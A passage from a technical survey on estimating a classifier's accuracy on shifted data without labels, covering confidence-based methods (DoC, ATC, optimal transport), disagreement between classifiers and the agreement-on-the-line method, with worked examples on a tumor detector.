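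Guillory and colleagues also fit a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the loss of confidence, using labeled datasets with known shifts, mostly artificial corruptions such as blur. The two losses no longer have to be equal, but the slope fitted on the known shifts must hold for the new one. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this regression reduced the average error of the estimates on natural shifts from 7.2 points to 5.0. It made the estimates worse for one network, which had seen synthetic corruptions during training, so its losses on the corrupted datasets probably predicted its losses elsewhere poorly. On photographs collected specifically to fool ImageNet classifiers, the regression was still off by 39 points.

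### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, which the first section introduced, uses confidence only to sort predictions into two groups. Garg and colleagues define a score $s(x)$ that should be high when the classifier is likely to be right, and choose a threshold $t$ on the validation set so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error:

$$P_S\big(s(x)<t\big)=1-\mathrm{Acc}_S(f),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{ATC}}=P_T\big(s(x)\ge t\big).$$

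One version of ATC scores each input by its maximum confidence $q(x)$, and the other by its negative entropy $\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$, which also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability. An input with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same maximum confidence as one with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their negative entropies are −0.69 and −1.04, so the first counts as the safer prediction, because the classifier has ruled out one class. With two classes, the maximum confidence determines the other probability, so both scores rank the inputs in the same order and the two versions of ATC return the same estimate.

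The threshold need not separate right from wrong predictions. ATC is exact when the mistakes it makes on individual inputs balance, that is, when as many correct predictions fall below the threshold as wrong ones fall above it:

$$P_T\big(s(x)<t,\ f(x)=y\big)=P_T\big(s(x)\ge t,\ f(x)\ne y\big).$$

The choice of $t$ enforces this balance on source data, and the method relies on it holding on target data too. Calibration isn't required, because the estimate depends only on the order of the scores. Garg and colleagues expect the balance to hold when the shift does not change the relative make-up of the two groups of misjudged inputs. They prove that it holds for one type of spurious correlation. They also show that, in the same model, it fails and ATC overestimates accuracy when the informative feature covers a narrower range in the target than in the source.

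### Ten predictions, three estimates

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions on source data, with confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45, and eight are correct. On ten target inputs its confidences are 0.98, 0.93, 0.85, 0.77, 0.69, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.38. (There must be at least three classes, since with two the confidence can't fall below 0.5.)

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
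|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the target confidences | 66.8% |
| Difference of confidences | 80 − (79.5 − 66.8) | 67.3% |
| ATC, maximum confidence | share of target confidences above 0.62 | 50% |

The first two estimates nearly agree because the average source confidence, 79.5%, is close to the source accuracy, 80%, so the DoC correction is only half a percentage point. For ATC, two of the ten source predictions are wrong, so the threshold must have two source confidences below it. Any threshold between 0.58 and 0.66 meets this condition and has five target confidences above it.

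The 17-point difference between ATC and the other two comes from rounding. ATC counts each prediction above the threshold as one correct answer and each one below it as none. On the source, the eight confidences above the threshold add up to 6.92, so rounding them up adds 1.08 correct predictions, and rounding the remaining two down removes 1.03. On the target, rounding up adds only 0.78 and rounding down removes 2.46. Most of that loss comes from the predictions at 0.57, 0.55 and 0.52, which ATC counts as errors even though average confidence counts each as slightly more than half a correct answer.

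We can't tell from the confidences which estimate is better. If predictions made at 0.55 are still right 55% of the time, average confidence is the better estimate. If the shift has made the classifier overconfident, the true accuracy is lower than the average confidence and may be close to ATC's estimate. But ATC can also underestimate accuracy. Suppose the wrong target predictions are those at 0.77, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.38, so that accuracy is 60%. ATC then counts two correct predictions (0.57 and 0.52) as wrong and one wrong prediction (0.77) as correct, so it estimates 50%.

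### Confidence optimal transport

Average confidence has an optimistic bias built in, because it credits the classifier with the probability of whichever class it likes best. Lu and colleagues limit this by using the class frequencies. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), gives every target input a label, with the labels in the same proportions as in the source, and chooses the assignment that fits the classifier's probabilities best. Optimal transport is the general problem of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of giving an input the label $\tilde y$ is the largest gap between any entry of the probability vector and the corresponding entry of the label, written as a 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. This works out to $1-p_{\tilde y}(x)$. The estimated error on $n$ target inputs is therefore

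$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{COT}}=\min_{\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-p_{\tilde y_i}(x_i)\big),$$

where the labels $\tilde y_i$ must have the source class frequencies. Without that restriction the best choice is always the top class and the formula reduces to average confidence. COT's estimate of the error is therefore never lower.

For the tissue detector, half the source patches are tumor, so COT has to label 500 of every 1,000 target patches as tumor, although 840 are dark. The optimal assignment gives the tumor label to 500 dark patches and the normal label to the other 340 dark patches and all 160 pale ones. The estimated accuracy is $(500\times0.75+340\times0.25+160\times0.875)/1000=0.60$. Under the new dye, the classes were equally common and the accuracy was 64%, so COT's estimate is much closer than the 77% from average confidence. Under label shift,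 where 90% of the patches contained tumor and the accuracy was 88%, the same estimate is 28 points too low.

Assuming that class frequencies are the same in source and target, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, which is the distance between the frequencies of the predicted classes and those of the true classes. A classifier that calls 84% of patches tumor when only 50% contain it has a pseudo-label shift of 34%, and its true error is at least 34%. The bound holds however badly calibrated the classifier is, but it only rules out extremely optimistic estimates. Equal class frequencies don't make the estimate exact either. On the detector's own source data, COT estimates an accuracy of 75%, but the true accuracy is 80%, because the detector calls 60% of patches tumor there and COT has to relabel some of them.

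COTT, a version of COT with a threshold, removes this error on the source data. It matches validation inputs to source labels and sets a threshold on the transport cost so that the number of matched pairs above it equals the number of validation errors. Its estimate of the target error is the share of target inputs whose transport cost is above that threshold. COTT needs the threshold to stay valid on the target data, as ATC does, and the class frequencies to stay stable, as COT does. Lu and colleagues found that COTT overestimated the error on online comments, where the class frequencies differ between source and target.

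*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies both versions to radar, with the training set's labels as the reference, and reports smaller errors than the usual baselines on measured radar data. The assumption looks fragile for radar, though, because how often a radar cell contains a target depends on what is in front of the radar.

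### Whether calibration survives a shift

*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) showed that deep networks confidently misclassified people of ages, and animals of breeds, that were absent from the training data. The standard reference is a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Guillory and colleagues report that, in this study, methods that improved calibration on source data seldom kept it under shift, and that averaging several independently trained networks worked best. Lu and colleagues note that calibration error in the same study tends to grow with the strength of the shift, but varies much more from one type of shift to another. This matters for DoC because a single gap measured on source data is unlikely to fit every type of shift.

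Lu and colleagues ran experiments on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew with the pseudo-label shift, so confidence was least reliable when the classifier had begun to favor some classes. This relationship is empirical, and it can't be used to check confidence without labels because measuring pseudo-label shift requires the true class frequencies.

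*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports more recent results from classifiers trained on one period of Telegram or Reddit data and then left unchanged. The table shows the paper's Telegram figures converted into accuracy, along with the estimate DoC would have given with January as the source.

| Month | True accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Difference of confidences (%) |
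|---|---|---|---|
| January | 86.6 | 78.8 | 86.6 |
| February | 76.0 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| March | 72.5 | 75.3 | 83.1 |
| April | 69.1 | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| May | 65.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 |

Accuracy fell by 21 points, but average confidence fell by only three. The classifier was underconfident by about eight points in January and overconfident by about ten in May. Its average confidence matched its accuracy in February only because it was changing from underconfident to overconfident. DoC did worse than average confidence in every later month because it kept correcting for the January underconfidence. The Reddit classifier shows the same pattern over four years, with accuracy falling from 84.7% to 65.5% and average confidence from 75.9% to 73.2%. In both cases confidence moved in roughly the right direction, so it could still serve as a warning, but neither average confidence nor DoC would have shown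 how much accuracy fell.

One likely cause of such a pattern is concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that concept shift invalidates calibration, so a model may stay confident in predictions that are now wrong. If only the labeling rule changes, the inputs and therefore the confidences stay the same, so every method in this section returns the same estimate as before. The same paper cites a 2025 method by Koebler and colleagues that tracks uncertainty incrementally and can be reliable if the shift is gradual and smooth rather than abrupt.

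### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence on source data, which can greatly reduce the error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' tests, it cut this error from 18.1 points to 6.0 on natural ImageNet shifts. In a 30-class task with photographs of subtypes missing from the source data, the error only fell from 44.0 points to 26.3. Scaling corrects the overconfidence measured on the validation set, but not the overconfidence that the shift adds.

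With two classes, temperature scaling has no effect on ATC, because it preserves the order of the confidences and the threshold moves with them. With three or more classes, the order can change. At temperature 1, an input with raw scores 4, 0 and 0 has a higher confidence (0.96) than one with raw scores 6, 3 and −6 (0.95), but at temperature 2 it has a lower one (0.79 against 0.82). Garg and colleagues found that scaling usually helped ATC, but not always. With the negative entropy score, scaling raised ATC's error on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 2.6 points to 4.9.

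A single temperature also can't fix errors that differ between classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes temperature scaling, DoC and ATC as one procedure that tunes a single parameter until the estimate matches accuracy on the validation set. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by this parameter, DoC subtracts it from each confidence, and ATC uses it as a threshold. When some classes are much rarer than others in the training data, the tuned estimate is right overall on the validation set, but predictions of common classes stay overconfident and those of rare classes underconfident.

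Their remedy is a separate parameter for each predicted class. They tested it on 197 shifts, which included artificial corruptions of imbalanced CIFAR data and skin lesion photographs from seven other collections. It reduced the average error of temperature scaling only slightly, from 7.3 points to 7.1, but reduced the average error of ATC applied after temperature scaling from 4.5 to 2.9.

They also describe the class-wise versions as robust to label shift, which the evidence supports only in part. When the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the class-wise versions reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too large to be useful. The accuracy of a predicted class depends on how common the classes are, so a parameter fitted to that accuracy on source data no longer fits when the frequencies change. For example, 75% of the detector's tumor predictions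 are right in the source, but 96% are right when tumors make up 90% of the patches.

### Binary classifiers, intervals and other measures

Much of the work on average confidence for deployed models concerns binary classifiers, which are common in tabular problems such as predicting which customers will cancel. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) provides theory for the method, including valid confidence intervals for its estimates. If the classifier is calibrated and the inputs are independent, each prediction is correct with probability $q_i$, so the number of correct predictions among $n$ has mean $\sum_i q_i$ and variance $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$, from which an interval can be computed. For the ten target confidences above, the standard deviation is 1.35 correct predictions, or 13.5 percentage points. With a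 thousand inputs and the same mix of confidences, it would be 1.35 points. The interval accounts only for random variation under calibration, so if the classifier is overconfident on the target, more inputs produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

In tests on synthetic data with covariate shift, Kivimäki and colleagues found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case. Because they controlled the shift exactly, the tests show how the estimators behave when covariate shift holds, but not how often it does. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a binary classifier with calibrated scores. Recalibrating on importance-weighted source examples is one way to get such scores under covariate shift. In the two-texture example, this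 would lower the confidence from 0.8 to 0.7. But recalibrating this way has the same problems as importance weighting when source and target overlap poorly.

Calibrated probabilities can also estimate recall, precision and the F1 score. A tumor prediction with confidence 0.75 counts as 0.75 of a true detection and 0.25 of a false alarm, and a patch classified as healthy with a tumor probability of 0.125 counts as 0.125 of a missed tumor. Adding these up gives the expected numbers of true detections, false alarms and missed tumors, which are enough to calculate all three metrics. The estimates tend to be worse than those for accuracy. In Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues' classification tests, methods with separate parameters for each class were off by an average of 14 points for F1 and 27 for precision, compared with 6 for accuracy. Without separate parameters, the F1 error was 21 points.

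*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) addresses inputs on which any calibration fitted to source data is unlikely to hold. The method uses the network's internal representation to measure how far each target input is from its nearest neighbors in the training set. It counts inputs beyond a cutoff as errors and applies a confidence-based estimator to the rest. This keeps confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs from inflating the accuracy estimate, but it can underestimate the accuracy of a classifier that handles those inputs well. For example, if the network's predictions ignored dye color but its internal representation did not, all patches with the new dye could count as errors even if the network classified them correctly.

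## Disagreement between classifiers as an estimate of error

If two classifiers give different answers for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Counting these disagreements requires neither labels nor confidence scores. But the classifiers may also agree on a wrong answer, so the methods in this section rely on assumptions about how the mistakes of different classifiers overlap.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

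Suppose three tumor detectors have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ on the target data. Assume that each is equally accurate on tumor and normal patches (symmetric errors). Assume also that their errors are independent given the label, so that among patches with the same label, a mistake by one detector makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $A_{12}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, which rearranges to

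$$(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)=2A_{12}-1.$$

The three pairs give three equations in three unknowns, and solving for the first detector gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

For example, suppose the agreements are $A_{12}=0.74$, $A_{13}=0.66$ and $A_{23}=0.62$. The right-hand sides of the pair equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $(2a_1-1)^2=0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$ and $a_1=0.9$. Substituting back gives $a_2=0.8$ and $a_3=0.7$. Unlike the methods in the previous two sections, this calculation uses no source data and assumes nothing about the kind of shift.

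Two detectors would not be enough, because an agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. Three detectors still leave a second solution to the equations, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every true label leaves all the agreements unchanged. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, rule out this second solution by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

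Jaffe and colleagues trace the idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the error rates of several observers without knowing the right answers. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) posed it as a general problem of estimating a model's error from unlabeled data, and gave a simple solution for cases where errors are symmetric and class frequencies are known.

### When the errors overlap or are lopsided

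The estimates can be badly off if the detectors' errors are not independent. Suppose the three accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but some patches are hard for all the detectors, so that each pair is wrong together on 2.5 more patches per 100 and right together on 2.5 more. Each agreement rises by five points, to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.67, and the formula returns about 92%, 84% and 75%. All three estimates are too high, but this can't be detected from the agreements, because detectors with those higher accuracies and independent errors would agree equally often. A fourth detector allows a partial check, since four accuracies would then have to fit six agreements. If the three detectors are identical, every agreement is 100% and so is every estimated accuracy, however bad the detectors are. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, and a later section describes the same problem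 in language models.

Unequal accuracy on the two classes can distort the estimate even more. Under the new dye from the earlier example, a detector was right on 98% of tumor patches and 30% of normal ones, or 64% overall when the classes are equally common. Any two of three such detectors with independent errors agree on 77% of patches, and the formula for symmetric errors then gives an estimated accuracy of 87%. Much of this agreement arises only because all three detectors label most patches as tumor.

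Jaffe and colleagues remove that part by working with covariances. Code a tumor prediction as $+1$ and a normal one as $-1$, let $b$ be the share of tumor patches minus the share of normal ones, and let $\pi_i$ be the balanced accuracy of detector $i$, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Then for two different detectors

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,f_j)=(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1).$$

In the dye example the covariance is 0.0784, which is $0.28^2$, and with $b=0$ the balanced accuracy comes out correctly at 64%. If $b$ is unknown, a similar quantity for all three detectors at once determines it. Three detectors suffice because their predictions on a patch can take eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: two accuracies for each detector and the share of tumor patches. The estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number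 of unlabeled inputs. In their main test on real data, separating gamma rays from background, Jaffe and colleagues used the estimates to weight the votes of ten classifiers. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote, although the classifiers' errors were not exactly independent. This shows that the estimates are useful as weights, which is an easier test than getting each accuracy right.

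Steinhardt and Liang (2016) apply the idea to a single model in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. They assume that the model's input splits into three parts that are independent given the label, and that the model adds up a separate score from each part. The three scores play the role of the three classifiers. The method allows the target data to be very different from the source. It also covers losses that depend on the model's probabilities, not just on whether its top choice is right. As with the flipped labels above, unlabeled data can't reveal which class is which, so the method picks the assignment that gives the lowest error.

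Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits that they altered to satisfy its three-part assumption. Each image combined pixels from three random images of the same digit, and the shift dimmed the pixels far from the center. The estimates followed the true loss closely as the dimming increased. Natural images may not satisfy the assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive element of their framework. They leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate.

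Logical relations between tasks also provide evidence of error. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, because nothing is both. Their method combines such constraints with the agreement among several classifiers for the same category, and infers the error rates and the true categories together. The constraints can also help to rule out the solution in which every label is reversed, because a phrase that no classifier put in either category would then be both a city and an animal. On four real datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. But few classification tasks have such constraints, and the method still misses shared mistakes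 that violate none of them.

### Two training runs of one network

Two neural networks with the same design and training data are unlikely to make independent errors. In practice, their errors overlap to a surprisingly regular degree. If two networks each have error $\varepsilon$, their disagreement can lie anywhere from 0, when they make identical predictions, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never err on the same input. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of networks on separate samples of the same kind of data and found that the disagreement was close to $\varepsilon$. For two classes, this means each network shares about half of its mistakes with the other.

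Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when both networks had the same training data and differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. This version is much more useful because it requires only a second training run. The earlier one requires a second labeled training set, which developers could instead use to measure accuracy directly, at least on source data. The table gives the averages for a ResNet18, a common image network, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on new photographs from the same collection.

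| What differs between the two runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training data | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of examples | 33.5 | 30.2 |

When two networks are trained on the same data, their disagreement understates the error by about three percentage points, because the shared data makes them more alike. In plots covering many network designs, the error of such networks was usually 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement, so a disagreement of 20% would correspond to an error of 20% to 26%.

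Nakkiran and Bansal had shown that disagreement tracks the large changes in error caused by training on more or less data. Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, which change error only slightly, and found that disagreement still tracked error. The squared correlation and Kendall's rank correlation between the two were generally above 0.85. They fell to around 0.7 and 0.6, respectively, when the comparison covered only networks trained with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) or only networks trained without it.

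These results concern data like the training data. To study shifted data, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error on all but three of the twelve shifts: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. Without labels, a user could not have known which shifts were the exceptions.

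### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement exceeds error on many inputs and falls below it on many others, and that these differences offset each other in the total. This contradicts the simple explanation that every input is either easy, so that all runs get it right, or hard, so that each run guesses at random. If that were so, disagreement and error would match on every input.

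Jiang and colleagues derive this balance from calibration. Consider all the networks that the training procedure could produce, and let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of them that predict class $k$ for input $x$. These vote shares act as the probabilities of an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs one combines. The ensemble satisfies class-aggregated calibration if, among all pairs of an input and a class with vote share $q$, the class is the true label in a fraction $q$ of the pairs. If $w(q)=\sum_k p(\tilde h_k(X)=q)$ denotes the total weight of the pairs with vote share $q$, the condition is

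$$\sum_k p\big(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)=q\,w(q).$$

A randomly chosen run is wrong on an input with probability one minus the vote share of the true class. Averaging over inputs and then applying the condition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]=\int_0^1(1-q)\sum_k p\big(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)\,dq=\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,w(q)\,dq.$$

Two randomly chosen runs disagree on $x$ if the first predicts some class $k$ and the second does not, which happens with probability $\sum_k\tilde h_k(x)\big(1-\tilde h_k(x)\big)$. The average of this probability over inputs is also $\int q(1-q)\,w(q)\,dq$, so expected disagreement equals expected error.

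On patches that 70% of runs label as tumor, two runs disagree with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these patches contain tumor. A single run is then wrong on 30% of the tumor patches and 70% of the normal ones, so its error rate is also $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. The majority vote is wrong on only 30% of the patches, so disagreement overstates the error of a system that uses the whole ensemble. If only half of such patches contain tumor after a change of dye, a single run's error rises to 50%, but the disagreement is still 42%.

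The theorem holds however the target differs from the source, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on the target. If it isn't, the gap between expected error and expected disagreement is at most the class-aggregated calibration error, which sums the violations of the condition over all values of $q$. In the four settings in the table, this bound was between 4 and 10 points, or three to four times the actual gap.

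The theorem also concerns an average over many runs, but in the experiments one pair was usually enough. Calibration can't explain this on its own, since an ensemble of only two networks is badly calibrated, with a calibration error above 40 points in all four settings. Jiang and colleagues point to the small variation between runs, which they measured but only partly explain.

### The objection that the argument is circular

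Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, accept the theorem but question its use. Their much shorter proof shows that the result has little to do with training several networks and holds for any classifier that outputs probabilities. If we draw two labels at random from one network's probabilities for an input, they differ with probability $1-\sum_k p_k(x)^2$. This is the error implied by the network's probabilities, so the theorem only restates that a calibrated model's predicted error is right on average. In theory, then, disagreement relies on the same kind of assumption as average confidence, namely calibration on the target distribution.

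Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that checking this assumption takes target labels, and anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from source data, which they tested. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They started with the inputs on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. All three of their measures of calibration error rose as they did so, on both datasets, and were higher overall on CINIC-10. The pattern was the same on ImageNet and PACS. Calibration is therefore least reliable on data with high disagreement, which is where a user most needs the estimate.

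The same experiment also contains evidence for using disagreement to estimate error. As Kirsch and Gal included more uncertain inputs, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. They conclude that ensembles show an intriguing regularity that the proposed calibration measures don't explain. Their objection removes the theoretical guarantee for shifted data but doesn't refute the empirical pattern, which has exceptions on PACS.

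Jiang and colleagues responded by adding this point as a caveat in the final version of their paper. They agree that without prior knowledge of calibration, one would need labeled test data, which would defeat the purpose, and add that calibration can probably be assumed when the test data resemble the training data. This is a reasonable defense of using disagreement in place of a labeled test set from the source distribution, but it helps little at a new hospital, where calibration is in doubt.

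### Choosing a better second model

A second run of the same network is a convenient comparison, but it may repeat many of the first run's mistakes. Let $f$ be the classifier under test and $h$ any other classifier, which we can call a check model. Wherever $h$ is right, $f$ disagrees with it exactly when $f$ is wrong. Disagreement and error can therefore differ only on inputs where $h$ is wrong, so

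$$\big|P_T(f(x)\neq h(x))-P_T(f(x)\neq y)\big|\le P_T(h(x)\neq y).$$

Suppose $f$ is wrong on 30% of the patches at the new hospital. If a second run also has an error of 30%, and both are wrong together on 25% of patches, they disagree on only 10%. A check model with an error of 5% would disagree with $f$ on between 25% and 35%. A good check model is therefore accurate on the target, even if it is too slow or too new to replace $f$. However, its accuracy there is unknown, so the inequality does not give a usable error bar. Another option is to compare networks of different architectures and calibrate the relationship on source data, as the section on the agreement line describes. A classifier trained to disagree with $f$ gives an upper bound on the error instead, and also has its own section.

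Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use adaptation to train check models on labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs together, so that the internal representations of the two sets of inputs look alike. They then use the check models' predictions in place of the missing labels. This can work well if the shift is a change of stain or scanner that the new representation removes.

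This method fails when the class frequencies change. If the representations have the same distribution in source and target, a check model must predict each class at the same rate in both. If half the source patches are tumor, an otherwise accurate check model would label about half the target patches as tumor, even at the hospital where 90% are. The crude detector from the earlier example labels 84% of that hospital's patches as tumor, so it would disagree with the check model on at least 34% of them, although its true error under label shift is 12%.

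Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, improve the check model step by step. They train an ensemble and treat the target inputs on which it disagrees with $f$ as probable mistakes of $f$. They add these inputs, with the ensemble's predicted labels, to the ensemble's training data, then retrain and repeat. The fraction of target inputs on which the final ensemble and $f$ disagree is the estimate of $f$'s error. The inputs on which they disagree also form a list of suspected mistakes, which ordinary accuracy estimation does not provide.

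Suppose $f$ is wrong on 30 of 100 patches and the first ensemble disagrees with it on 12, of which 10 are real mistakes. Training on those 12 can teach the ensemble to recognize similar patches, so a later round might find 28 of the mistakes along with 4 false alarms, for an estimated error of 32%. The false alarms are the main risk, because the ensemble trains on its own wrong labels and may extend them to other patches. The method also needs some initial disagreement. If a new dye causes every member of the first ensemble to make the same mistakes as $f$, there are no suspected mistakes to learn from, and repeating the procedure does not change the estimate.

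## Predicting accuracy from the agreement line

The theorem that equates disagreement with error requires an ensemble that is calibrated on the target data, and a user can't check that without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, drop this requirement. They measure how the agreement between two networks changes from source to target and infer from it how accuracy changes, instead of treating the agreement itself as an estimate of accuracy.

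The agreement-line method builds on *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller and colleagues reported that plotting many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy often gives points close to a straight line. The line fits best after a probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into the position on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it spreads out accuracies near 100%. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, also found that source and target accuracy are correlated. We can use the line's slope and intercept to convert source accuracy into target accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

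### Two lines that nearly coincide

Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks. They plotted each network's source and target accuracy, and in a second plot, each pair of networks' source and target agreement, using the probit transform for both. Only the accuracy plot needs labels. When the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies were widely scattered, the agreements were too.

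The table gives their results for eight shifts. The fit is the squared correlation, which is 1 if every point lies on the line.

| Shift | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | Fit: accuracy | Fit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
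| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

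CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected imitations of CIFAR-10. The last three rows cover satellite images, the tissue patches from five hospitals, and photographs from wildlife cameras. Baek and colleagues count a fit of at least 0.95 as strong and one of at most 0.75 as weak. They chose these cutoffs only to sort the eight shifts, and their further results show that the two lines get gradually closer as the fit improves.

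### ALine-S and ALine-D

The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, needs a collection of networks, labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs. It computes the agreement of every pair of networks on source inputs and on target inputs, applies the probit transform, and fits a line through the resulting points. This gives a slope $\hat a$ and an intercept $\hat b$. It then applies the same line to the source accuracy of the network $h$ under test:

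$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T(h)=\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h))+\hat b\big).$$

For a network with 60% source accuracy on the satellite images, the probit of 0.60 is 0.253. The agreement line maps this to $0.954\times0.253-0.121=0.121$, or an accuracy of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which a user without labels doesn't have, gives $0.952\times0.253-0.163=0.078$, or 53.1%. The 1.7-point difference comes almost entirely from the intercepts and is close to the average error of ALine-S on this shift, 1.4 points.

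ALine-S gives two networks with the same source accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them behaves oddly on the target. ALine-D also uses each network's own target agreements. Let $u_S(h)$ and $u_T(h)$ be the probits of a network's source and target accuracy, and let $v_S(h,h')$ and $v_T(h,h')$ be the probits of a pair's source and target agreement. If both lines have slope $a$ and intercept $b$, averaging the accuracy line over two networks and subtracting the agreement line cancels $b$:

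$$\frac{u_T(h)+u_T(h')}{2}=v_T(h,h')+a\left(\frac{u_S(h)+u_S(h')}{2}-v_S(h,h')\right).$$

Every term on the right can be measured without target labels except $a$, which ALine-D takes from the fitted agreement line. Each pair of networks gives one equation, in which the unknowns are the two networks' target accuracies. Three networks give three equations in three unknowns. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D finds the least-squares solution.

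For example, suppose networks A, B and C have source accuracies of 60%, 55% and 50%, and the slope is 0.954 as before.

| Pair | Source agreement | Target agreement expected from the line | Target agreement observed | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 58% | 53% | 51% | 0.013 |
| A, C | 54% | 49% | 47% | −0.050 |
| B, C | 52% | 47% | 47% | −0.063 |

The solution for A is the sum of the two values that involve A minus the one that doesn't, $0.013-0.050+0.063=0.026$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 54.8% from ALine-S. The estimates for B and C stay at about 50% and 45% under both methods. ALine-D lowers only A's estimate because A agrees with the other two less often than the line predicts. But agreement doesn't show which network is wrong when two of them differ. If A had become right on inputs where B and C fail, the agreements could be the same, and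 ALine-D would then give the same estimate.

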